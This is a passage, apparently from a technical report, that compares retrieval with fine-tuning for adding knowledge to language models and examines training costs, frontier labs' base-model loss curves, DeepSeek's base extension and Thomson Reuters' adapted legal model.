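The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage, and the search only had to find that passage. Ten paraphrases is also very little rewriting compared with later work.

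Retrieval helped less on subjects partly covered by the models' original training. On anatomy questions, Mistral's score rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with further training. Across five such subjects, retrieval beat further training in 28 of 30 comparisons. However, the retrieval scores use whichever number of passages worked best on each test, and a bad choice could lower the score. In one version of the chemistry test, Llama 2 scored 37% with no passages and 28% with one.

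Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison on events from 2024, using questions that require combining several pieces of information. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% without help, 32.0% after training on the text and 65.4% with retrieval. Training on questions and answers did best, at 81.3%, but the training and test questions came from the same passages, so the model had practiced on much of what the test covered. The same kind of training also raised Mistral's score on general science questions from about 35% to 80%, so part of the gain may come from learning how to pick the right option rather than from learning recent facts.

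### Facts that keep changing

Many facts change repeatedly, and a useful system has to know what was true when. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, collected facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who ran a company or coached a team. In their data, the title of world's richest person changed hands six times. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Question about | No update | LoRA | Retrieval | Repeated searches | Retrieval with a timeline |
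|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent fact | 11.3% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 64.5% | 92.4% |
| One subject at several dates | 1.4% | 4.1% | 39.9% | 47.3% | 63.8% |
| Several subjects and dates | 1.7% | 10.2% | 17.0% | 32.2% | 61.0% |
| Facts from before 2024 | 46.0% | 35.1% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 50.5% |

LoRA taught the model many single facts, but the model could almost never combine them. Ordinary retrieval did better on recent facts but much worse on old ones. The same thing happened to GPT-4o, a stronger model, which dropped from 61.3% to 9.9% on facts from before 2024. The retrieval collection contained only newer facts, so a question about 2014 brought up passages from 2024 or 2025, and the models seem to have relied on them.

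Liu and colleagues' own method, in the last column, also takes dates into account. It ranks each passage by

Score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the time between the passage's date and the period the question asks about, or zero if the passage falls within that period. τ sets how quickly relevance fades with time, and α sets the relative weight of subject and date. The system then arranges what it finds on a timeline and prompts the model to add older events from memory. Without that prompt, GPT-4o's score on old facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The facts were still stored in the model, so changing the retrieval system was enough to recover them, whereas recovering a fact that fine-tuning has overwritten usually requires more training.

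The best evidence for stronger models with web search comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. No model reached 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. People who could search the web, and had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 31%. The test didn't include a fine-tuned model, but it shows how much search can add when the weights contain almost nothing useful.

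Search also works better when the model already knows something about the subject. People found these questions about as hard as those in BrowseComp, an older benchmark, but models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new ones. On the older questions, a model can often guess the answer and use search to confirm it. In a separate experiment, six models averaged 26.1% without a search tool, but 6.2% with one after researchers removed every document that supported the right answer. An outdated model may therefore do worse on hard questions than a current model with the same search engine.

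Simple retrieval can also fail to find text that is in the collection. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) tested models on combustion science. They averaged 23% with no text, 87% when given the exact source, and 58% when the system had to find the source among 2,982 relevant passages. With a collection of related text that didn't contain the answers, they averaged 21%, slightly worse than with no text.

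### Knowledge that a model has to work with

In most of these tests, a model can answer by finding a fact in a passage and repeating it, but to program in an unfamiliar language it has to apply many rules at once on every line.

C3 AI, a business software company, has a private language called the C3 AI Type System for defining data and business logic. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting a model to write code for it. In each of the benchmark's 97 tasks, the model fills in an empty function from a description, and automatic tests check the result. With a single search of the documentation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11% of the tasks, no measurable improvement over having no documentation. As agents with tools for exploring the platform, they passed 60% to 61% but took about two minutes per response. Narwhal,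 an open-weight model with 27 billion weights that C3 AI had trained further on its own code, passed 74% and took under a second per response.

These are the company's own figures, on its own test. With only 97 tasks, the 13-point lead over the agents is about twice its standard error, so luck could account for some of it. C3 AI also doesn't say whether it checked Narwhal's training code for copies of the test functions. The agents' results suggest that relying on a single search caused much of the problem, since better access to the same platform raised the score by about 50 points. The speed advantage is more convincing than the accuracy advantage, at least for a tool that completes code while someone types.

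Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, provide independent evidence from two recent Python libraries. They gave each model the exact specifications of every function it needed, so it didn't have to search for them. For DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, this raised the pass rate on one library from 30% to only 39%. Models often misused the correct information they were given. In one case, a multiplication function required at least one of the library's own arrays, as its specification stated, but the model passed it an ordinary input.

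The researchers then had smaller models write thousands of practice problems with solutions, removed the faulty ones, and trained each model on its own examples using LoRA. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 16% of the tasks for the same library without help, 25% with the specifications, 36% after training, and 38% with both. Training beat perfect documentation in five of six combinations of model and library. After training, the Qwen model's score on a standard test of ordinary programming fell slightly, from 85.4% to 84.0%. However, the models were small or fairly old, and they could not run their code and fix the errors.

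*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models even further apart in size. After training on 4,633 verified examples of the programming language FORM, a model with 8 billion weights beat one with 756 billion by more than 20 points. But the larger model had only 6,000 characters of documentation, perhaps two or three pages. A longer manual with worked examples would have been a fairer test.

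### When training is cheaper than a longer prompt

If training costs T once and saves k input tokens on every request, at a price of p per token, it becomes cheaper than the longer prompt after

N = T / (k × p)

requests. Take the 1.3 million tokens of articles and books from the earlier experiments on rewriting. At the cheaper of the prices worked out there, generating the synthetic text and training on it costs about $330. Staff time for preparing the data and testing the model would cost far more, so assume a total of $20,000. Assume also that retrieval adds 5,000 tokens to each request and that input costs $1 per million tokens, which makes half a cent per request. Training then becomes cheaper after 4 million requests. Counting only the $330, it would take 66,000.

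A lower token price favors retrieval. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives a price of $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI. At that price, the break-even point rises to 27 million requests. Larger training runs also take longer to pay off. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters spent just under $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its own model. At half a cent per request, recovering that would take up to 90 million requests.

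Training compares better on cost when the alternative is an agent. If two minutes of tool use consumed 200,000 input tokens, each request would cost 20 cents, and the $20,000 project would pay for itself after 100,000 requests. All of these figures hold only if the trained model costs the same per token to run as the model it replaces. A smaller model could be cheaper, but a company that rents its own chips also pays for them while they sit idle.

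Prompt caching lowers the cost of long prompts. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can store these numbers and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with the same text. Cached tokens cost half the normal price for GPT-4o mini and a quarter for Google's Gemini 2 Flash. The provider's savings can be much larger. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports that a small model on a laptop graphics card took 48 seconds to handle a request with about 65,000 tokens of new text, but 0.2 seconds when it could reuse stored results, a reduction by a factor of 237.

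Caching works well for a fixed handbook at the start of every prompt, but much less well for retrieved passages, which differ from one question to the next. A 50,000-token handbook costs 5 cents per request at the full price and 1.25 cents at a quarter of it. Suppose training on it also costs $20,000, and each later update costs $2,000 for retraining and testing. The table gives the number of requests in the first year at which training becomes cheaper:

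| How often the facts change | Instead of 5,000 retrieved tokens | Instead of the full handbook, no caching | Instead of the full handbook, cached at a quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 million | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 4 times a year | 5.6 million | 560,000 | 2.2 million |
| Monthly | 8.8 million | 880,000 | 3.5 million |
| Daily | 150 million | 15 million | 60 million |

Replacing the cached handbook after a change costs 5 cents, because the model reads the new version at full price only once. The trained model also gives outdated answers until the company finishes retraining it, which the table doesn't reflect.

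There are other ways to shorten a prompt. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a compact replacement for the numbers stored for each document. The replacement can take up about a tenth as many tokens. When a document changes, the developer only has to retrain its replacement. For long conversations, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared resending the whole history each time with extracting the important facts once. Extraction became cheaper after 9 to 13 turns, even with caching.

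### Choosing a method

Retrieval is usually the better choice for facts that change often, such as prices, news and regulations. It also suits work that needs citations, because the system records the passages it supplied, so a reader can check them. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds cases where answers must follow an official source, such as a company's internal wiki. Sometimes retrieval is the only option, because fine-tuning requires access to the weights, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that closed models don't provide it.

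Fine-tuning makes more sense when the knowledge is stable, the same model handles millions of requests, or the company needs a skill that the model doesn't learn well from documentation. It's easier to justify if the company can check the output automatically, as with code.

The two methods can also work together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a model trained on EntiGraph's synthetic text came close to a strong retrieval system without having the documents at run time, and did better still with retrieval added. But in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, training made the models' answers with retrieval less accurate, possibly because it damaged their ability to use the passages. A company that combines the methods should therefore test the trained model with retrieval.

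Before paying for training, a company can take questions its retrieval system gets wrong and put the correct text in the prompt by hand. If the model then answers correctly, as it mostly did in combustion science, the company should improve its search. If it still fails, as DeepSeek-V3 did on most of the library tasks, better search won't be enough, and training is worth trying.

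## What frontier developers' own models show

The companies with the most capable models rarely say whether a new release started from random weights or from an older model. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models on 22 November 2026, although Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on 4 December. The two companies were arguing about how to slow AI development, but their figures are also the best public evidence of how much their base models have changed from one release to the next.

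### OpenAI's base models

OpenAI tested 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI's base models improve as much in six months as they previously did in three and a half years.

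Much of the earlier period was even flatter than that average. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. Its loss was about 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. This means GPT-4.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 41.6%, compared with about 40.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI soon announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to software developers. OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model were well ahead of it.

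OpenAI may have kept its old base for three years because it could not replace it. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the company spent about two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a new model, code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That fits the timing of the sudden improvement. If this account is right, the long gap is weak evidence that keeping old weights is the better choice, since OpenAI was trying to replace them.

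### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan replied that loss misses a large part of recent progress. The evidence compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, lists these figures:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
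| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

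OpenAI's score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. The best models on Epoch's own index have been improving by about 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are similar, 22 points is about 16 months of progress, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, because o1 and o3 were OpenAI's first reasoning models. Part of the improvement comes from extra reasoning, which the user pays for with each use.

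GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so extensive post-training on an ordinary base beat light post-training on a better one. The quality of the base still mattered, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and neither was a reasoning model. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested the same idea on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base of each model is publicly known, so Ivanov could measure its loss directly. A simple formula using the base's loss and the model's release date predicted scores on Epoch's index well (R² = 0.90). For two models whose bases had the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3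 points a year in total, so about 52% of that rate (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) didn't require a base with lower loss.

That is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep an existing base, but post-training alone may not sustain half the usual pace indefinitely. The models in the sample had many different bases, some of them new, and a new base may be easier to post-train in ways its loss doesn't reflect. The 18 months also covered the early growth of reasoning models, when developers were still finding easy improvements.

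The timing of progress at each company also suggests that post-training was responsible for much of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat at the time. In a recent comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests this was because Anthropic made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later.

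In 2026 the pattern reversed at OpenAI. Loss fell steeply, while Epoch's index and a similar one from METR stayed on trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. Until someone tests it, the large drop in loss is not good evidence that OpenAI's new base model made its finished models improve any faster.

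### How reliable the losses are

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the loss without making the model better or worse. Suppose the errors on a file of code add up to 900 and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.90. A new tokenizer that splits it into 950 tokens gives a loss of 0.947 for an equally good model, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. The 0.047 difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

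OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens from code and the chart is uncorrected, GPT-4o's base was a bigger improvement on GPT-4's than it seems. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all use the newer tokenizer, so this wouldn't affect comparisons among them.

OpenAI also acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code. Because every model predicted the same code, some of the random error cancels out when the models are compared. But one company's code is an unusual sample, and a model trained on more code in the same style would do better on it without being a better base in general.

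The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that recent models train on more code than older ones. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because models that did well on one kind of text usually did well on the others, and the choice of text barely changed the 52% result. Ivanov used web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and adjusted the measurements for differences between tokenizers. But those were open-weight models, so OpenAI's sudden drop could still be partly due to its choice of code.

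Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show whether two models share weights. In Ibrahim and colleagues' German experiment, the updated model and the fresh one reached the same average loss from different starting points. The three Claude Sonnets could likewise share one base or have three similar bases. A lower loss doesn't prove that a developer trained from scratch, because continued pretraining can also reduce loss.

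### Inferring shared bases from cutoffs and prices

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tried to work out which OpenAI models shared a base from their knowledge cutoffs and prices. Models with different cutoffs probably have different bases, because post-training is a poor way to add a year of new facts. Models with similar prices are probably about the same size, because larger models cost more to run.

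OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for both GPT-4o and o1, and the two models have equal losses. Both facts fit the guess that o1 is GPT-4o with more post-training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 has a cutoff of June 2024, the same as GPT-4.1. AI Futures Project concluded that this version was built on GPT-4.1, and that the version OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 was built on GPT-4o. This would explain why the two versions had quite different benchmark scores.

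A shared cutoff is weak evidence of a shared base, because a developer can train several models on the same text. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both have a cutoff of October 2023, but GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and cost 15 times as much per output token. A different cutoff is stronger evidence of a different base, but it doesn't show that the developer started from random weights. AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI could continue pretraining an old base on recent web pages, and counts the result as effectively a new base.

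GPT-5.2 may be an example of such an update. Its cutoff is August 2025, almost a year later than GPT-5's, yet its base had about the same loss as GPT-4's. This is consistent with OpenAI adding recent text to an existing base, but also with a new pretraining run that gave disappointing results. When forum users asked GPT-5.2 about events from each month, it did noticeably worse on those between mid-2024 and mid-2025 than on earlier ones. It may have trained only briefly on text from that period, or it may have learned the facts but have trouble recalling them.

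Prices are an even less reliable guide to model size. AI Futures Project estimated that GPT-4.5 was about 5 times the size of GPT-4o, not the 15 times that prices suggested. Large models are harder to run efficiently, which raises their price, and OpenAI may also have wanted to discourage heavy use. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% without changing the model, so estimates of its size based on price would have been very different before and after the cut.

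The group's main prediction also seems to have been wrong. It thought GPT-5 would probably be GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with reasoning training added. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5 took less compute in total. Even the base of the later GPT-5.2 had a loss closer to GPT-4's than to GPT-4.5's. The clues were more useful for classifying existing models than for predicting what OpenAI would do next.

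Outsiders still make such guesses. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov infers from the loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing to pretrain existing bases. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 benefited from more efficient new methods. This is plausible, but Nesov had also estimated that the first pretraining run for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut that figure to roughly a quarter after Anthropic's disclosures.

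### How DeepSeek extended one base

DeepSeek publishes its weights and describes its training, so there is less need to guess how it updates its models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For V3.1, released in August 2025, the company further trained the original V3 base on long documents. According to the model card, this took 630 billion tokens in passages of up to about 32,000 tokens, then 209 billion in passages of up to about 128,000.

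The extension used 839 billion tokens in total, 5.7% as many as the original pretraining. The 6 × N × D rule gives 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the extension and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the original run. But the rule omits part of the computation in the attention layers, which compare each token with the ones before it and so do more computation per token on long passages.

DeepSeek reports that V3's main pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, or about 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. V3 had also gone through a shorter version of the same extension, which used about 126 billion tokens in two equal stages and took 119,000 hours. That is roughly 940,000 hours per trillion tokens, about five times the rate for the main pretraining.

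| | Tokens | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |
| V3.1 extension, at the pretraining rate | 839 billion | 150,000 | $0.3 million |
| V3.1 extension, at the rate of V3's own extension | 839 billion | 790,000 | $1.6 million |

The cost is probably between the two estimates, because three quarters of V3.1's extra tokens came in the shorter, cheaper passages. The update was still much cheaper than starting again, but the saving may have been closer to 75% than to the 94% estimated from the token count. An update with news articles and ordinary web pages would mostly use shorter passages and avoid much of the extra cost.

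DeepSeek built V3.1 mainly to handle longer inputs and to combine reasoning and ordinary answers in one model. V3.1 shows that a developer can extend a large base model at moderate cost. Because DeepSeek did not also train a model from scratch on the same text, V3.1 does not show that the extended model is as good as a new one.

DeepSeek then trained this line of models on another 946 billion tokens for V3.2, while switching to a form of attention that uses only some of the earlier tokens. So old weights can be reused after at least some design changes. DeepSeek kept using the same base, with modifications, for at least a year. It has since released V4 Pro, which Ivanov left out of the study because it did not fit on a machine that could handle models with a trillion weights. V4 Pro is therefore probably much larger than V3 and built on a different base.

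### Repeating post-training or carrying it over

A base model updated through continued pretraining lacks the assistant's skills, and the old post-training was fitted to the weights as they were before that update. Training the finished assistant on raw text instead doesn't solve the problem, because it may forget how to follow instructions or use tools.

The developer can reuse its instructions, sample answers and automatic tests because they are not tied to particular weights. It can also train the refreshed base on answers written by the old assistant, a form of distillation. But the new model has to produce its own answers during reinforcement learning, and the developer has to test the finished assistant again for safety and reliability.

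How much this matters depends on post-training's share of total compute. AI Futures Project put that share at under 5% for ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o, and guessed that it was between 20% and 90% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's post-training has also grown relative to pretraining. V3's post-training took about 5,000 GPU hours, or 0.2% of the hours used for pretraining, while V3.2's cost over 10% as much as pretraining.

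Suppose that refreshing a base takes 5.7% of the compute of the original pretraining, going by the number of tokens in DeepSeek's extension. The table gives the cost of an updated model as a share of the cost of a new one, including post-training for both:

| Post-training's share of a new model's compute | Update, repeating all post-training | Update, repeating a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6% |
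| 20% | 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 53% | 13% |
| 90% | 91% | 19% |

If post-training takes half of the compute, a developer that keeps the old base but has to repeat all of the post-training saves less than half. It therefore has a strong incentive to find a way to carry the old post-training over.

The simplest way is arithmetic on the weights. The developer subtracts the old base from the old assistant, which leaves the changes made by post-training, and adds them to the refreshed base:

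new assistant = new base + (old assistant − old base)

This takes a few operations per weight and no training. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Meta's open-weight models with 70 billion weights. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of its assistant version, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. On average, the result reached about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. Some of the shortfall may come from improvements Meta made to its post-training for Llama 3.1, which the Llama 3 difference couldn't include.

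*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) did the same with the 8-billion-weight versions and got a model that followed instructions better than Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant. The combined models were also better starting points for further fine-tuning than the base model alone. A developer could therefore add the difference, then run a shorter round of post-training to fix what went wrong. Nobody has established how short that round could be, so the "fifth" in the table is only an illustration.

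The method works best when the two bases are closely related. If two models were trained from different random weights, the same position in each can have unrelated functions, and a change that helps one may be meaningless in the other. If the models differ in size, the subtraction and addition aren't possible. In tests on copies from different points in a single pretraining run, the transfer worked less well when the copies were further apart. This gives a developer another reason to make small, frequent updates to one base. Both studies used models from before most developers did reinforcement learning on a large scale, and it isn't clear how well long reasoning or the use of complicated tools would carry over.

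### Why developers seldom replace a base

Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models includes post-training, according to a clarification discussed on *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure covers some models that advanced the frontier, and many models took considerably less compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure on the day Kaplan's reply appeared. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

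At the two rates used in the earlier cost example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million or $740 million, which is the most that one of these models would have cost in rented chips, excluding experiments and staff. When models share weights, the same compute can count towards several models' totals. If one base takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and three models each add 10^25, each model's total is 9 × 10^25, but the developer has used only 1.1 × 10^26 for all three. Epoch AI raises a similar problem with synthetic data, since it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data.

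A leading company probably faces bigger obstacles to starting over than the chips for one final training run. A released model depends on a long series of adjustments to its data, pretraining and post-training. Some of those adjustments no longer work with a new base, so the new assistant may at first be worse at tasks that customers rely on. The staff time needed to find and fix these problems may cost more than the compute.

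The existing base is also likely to be unusually good, because the company chose it after many experiments and possibly some failed runs. A new base has to outperform it, perhaps on the first full-scale attempt. Better methods probably guarantee this if the old base is two years old, but may not if it is only nine months old. A developer that wants a much larger base may also need to wait for chips that can train it and run it at a reasonable price. Developers still start new runs despite these obstacles. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

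Both Kaplan and McCandlish credit better algorithms with much of the recent progress. That favors starting over only if the improvements don't work on old weights. Anthropic's figures for the three Sonnets suggest that better post-training does work on them. For pretraining, Patel and Han (2026) provide some evidence from small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the period, and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain.

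If the two gains multiply, recipes account for about a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That share is only a very rough estimate of the progress available only to a developer who starts over, because some recipe changes, such as a better learning-rate schedule, also work in continued training, and old weights can't get the full benefit of better data. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, a one-third share would make a fresh start take less compute than continued training after about 27 months for a developer adding 5 trillion new tokens to 15 trillion old ones, and after about 54 months for one adding 1 trillion. The models in this experiment were trained with at most 10^19 FLOP each, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's 10^26, so the split could be quite different at the frontier.

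## Companies that adapted an existing model, and companies that started over

Companies outside the leading AI labs face the same choice with less money. They can further train a model that someone else paid to train, or they can build their own. In 2026 several described what they did, and some said what it cost. Nearly all of the figures come from the companies themselves, often from product launches, and companies have little reason to write about models they abandoned. These cases are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of how often it works.

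### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, a language model for legal, tax and news work. According to Lorica, who interviewed its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, the company had first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models improved at the target tasks but got worse at other things.

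The company built Thomson from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for each token. *Thomson*, the model's technical report, describes several stages of training, all of which could change every weight. The company first adjusted the model's values and its answers on political subjects, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. It then continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, which the company and a data firm chose from a pool of 19 trillion, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. After that, it trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning in which the model practiced using the company's own research tools.

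Unusually, Thomson Reuters continued pretraining from a finished assistant instead of a base model. To protect the assistant's skills, it mixed in older kinds of data, limited how far the model could drift, and ran a small set of benchmarks throughout to catch any losses. These are the scores before and after:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (average of 10 tests) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 78.4% |
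| Tax (average of 2 tests) | 81.9% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| News research | 77.2% | 76.2% | 80.9% |
| Following instructions | 85.6% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| Long documents | 53.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics | 94.9% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Coding | 43.9% | 40.9% | 39.9% |
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0% | 73.6% | 78.5% |

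The overall gain of 5.5 points put Thomson ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 and one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. But about half of that gain came from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long documents. On the other 22, the average gain was 2.8 points. Almost all of the improvement on long documents had appeared by the Snowdon stage, before the model had trained on any legal text, so it can't be a result of the company's data.

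Chen, Parker and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but the scores they report also fell by 2.5 points for factual accuracy and 6.4 for robustness. These losses are small compared with those in many of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, and the gain in legal performance is real progress for a model that was already good.

It is less clear how much the training adds once a model has access to the right documents. Thomson Reuters (2026) argued in its launch announcement that its training produced gains that access to content alone does not. On the company's test of legal research, where every model had the same tools, Thomson scored 88.9% and the original Qwen 87.3%. The difference was much larger on a set of legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, where the score rose from 70.6% to 85.7%.

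Thomson's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. At the launch, Thomson Reuters compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on legal research, and Thomson beat both when all three could use Thomson Reuters content. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026) quotes the company's head of evaluations as saying that Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" when it could search only the web. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Thomson on the legal research test in the technical report.

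The company also had experts compare answers from more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system wrote them. The experts preferred Thomson to all five rivals, including GPT-5.6 Sol, by 54% to 33% with the rest tied. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals could search only the web. The comparison is a fair test of the products a lawyer might choose between, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

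### What "a fraction of the cost" means

Thomson Reuters estimates that the final training run cost under $450,000 in chips, about 1.1% of the roughly $40 million it spent on the whole project, including staff, experts and experiments. A company that budgeted for a similar project from the chip cost alone would therefore greatly underestimate the total.

Even the $450,000 looks low. The company had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and the run took three weeks, so it used up to 185,000 chip-hours. At that maximum, the cost comes to $2.43 per chip-hour, barely more than the $2.35 that one-year contracts for the older, slower H100 reached in March 2026. The run may have used fewer chips, or the company may have received a good price, since the cloud provider Lambda was a partner in the project. At $5 per chip-hour, the full cluster would have cost about $930,000, which is still only 2.3% of $40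 million.

The 200 billion tokens probably account for less than half of that. Training on them took 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which costs between $29,000 and $150,000 at the two rates used earlier. Most of the rest presumably went on the later stages, particularly reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate long answers before learning from them.

The announcement compares the $40 million with the billions that frontier labs spend. That leaves out what Alibaba spent on Qwen, which Thomson Reuters got for free, and it compares one specialized model with companies that develop many general ones. But $40 million may overstate the cost of the next version, because Chen, Parker and colleagues report that most of it went on research and infrastructure they can use again. A technical team of no more than three dozen people took three months to get from their first experiments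 with Qwen3.5 to a finished model. If each person costs $400,000 a year and the company rents the whole cluster throughout at $2.43 an hour, those three months would cost about $5.6 million, plus the cost of the legal and tax experts.

The project's most lasting product may be this repeatable process. LawNext reports that the company has switched open-weight base models nearly half a dozen times as better ones came out. Each time, it kept its data, tests and training code and discarded the weights. It benefits from other companies' new base models without paying for them, but has to redo its own training after each switch.

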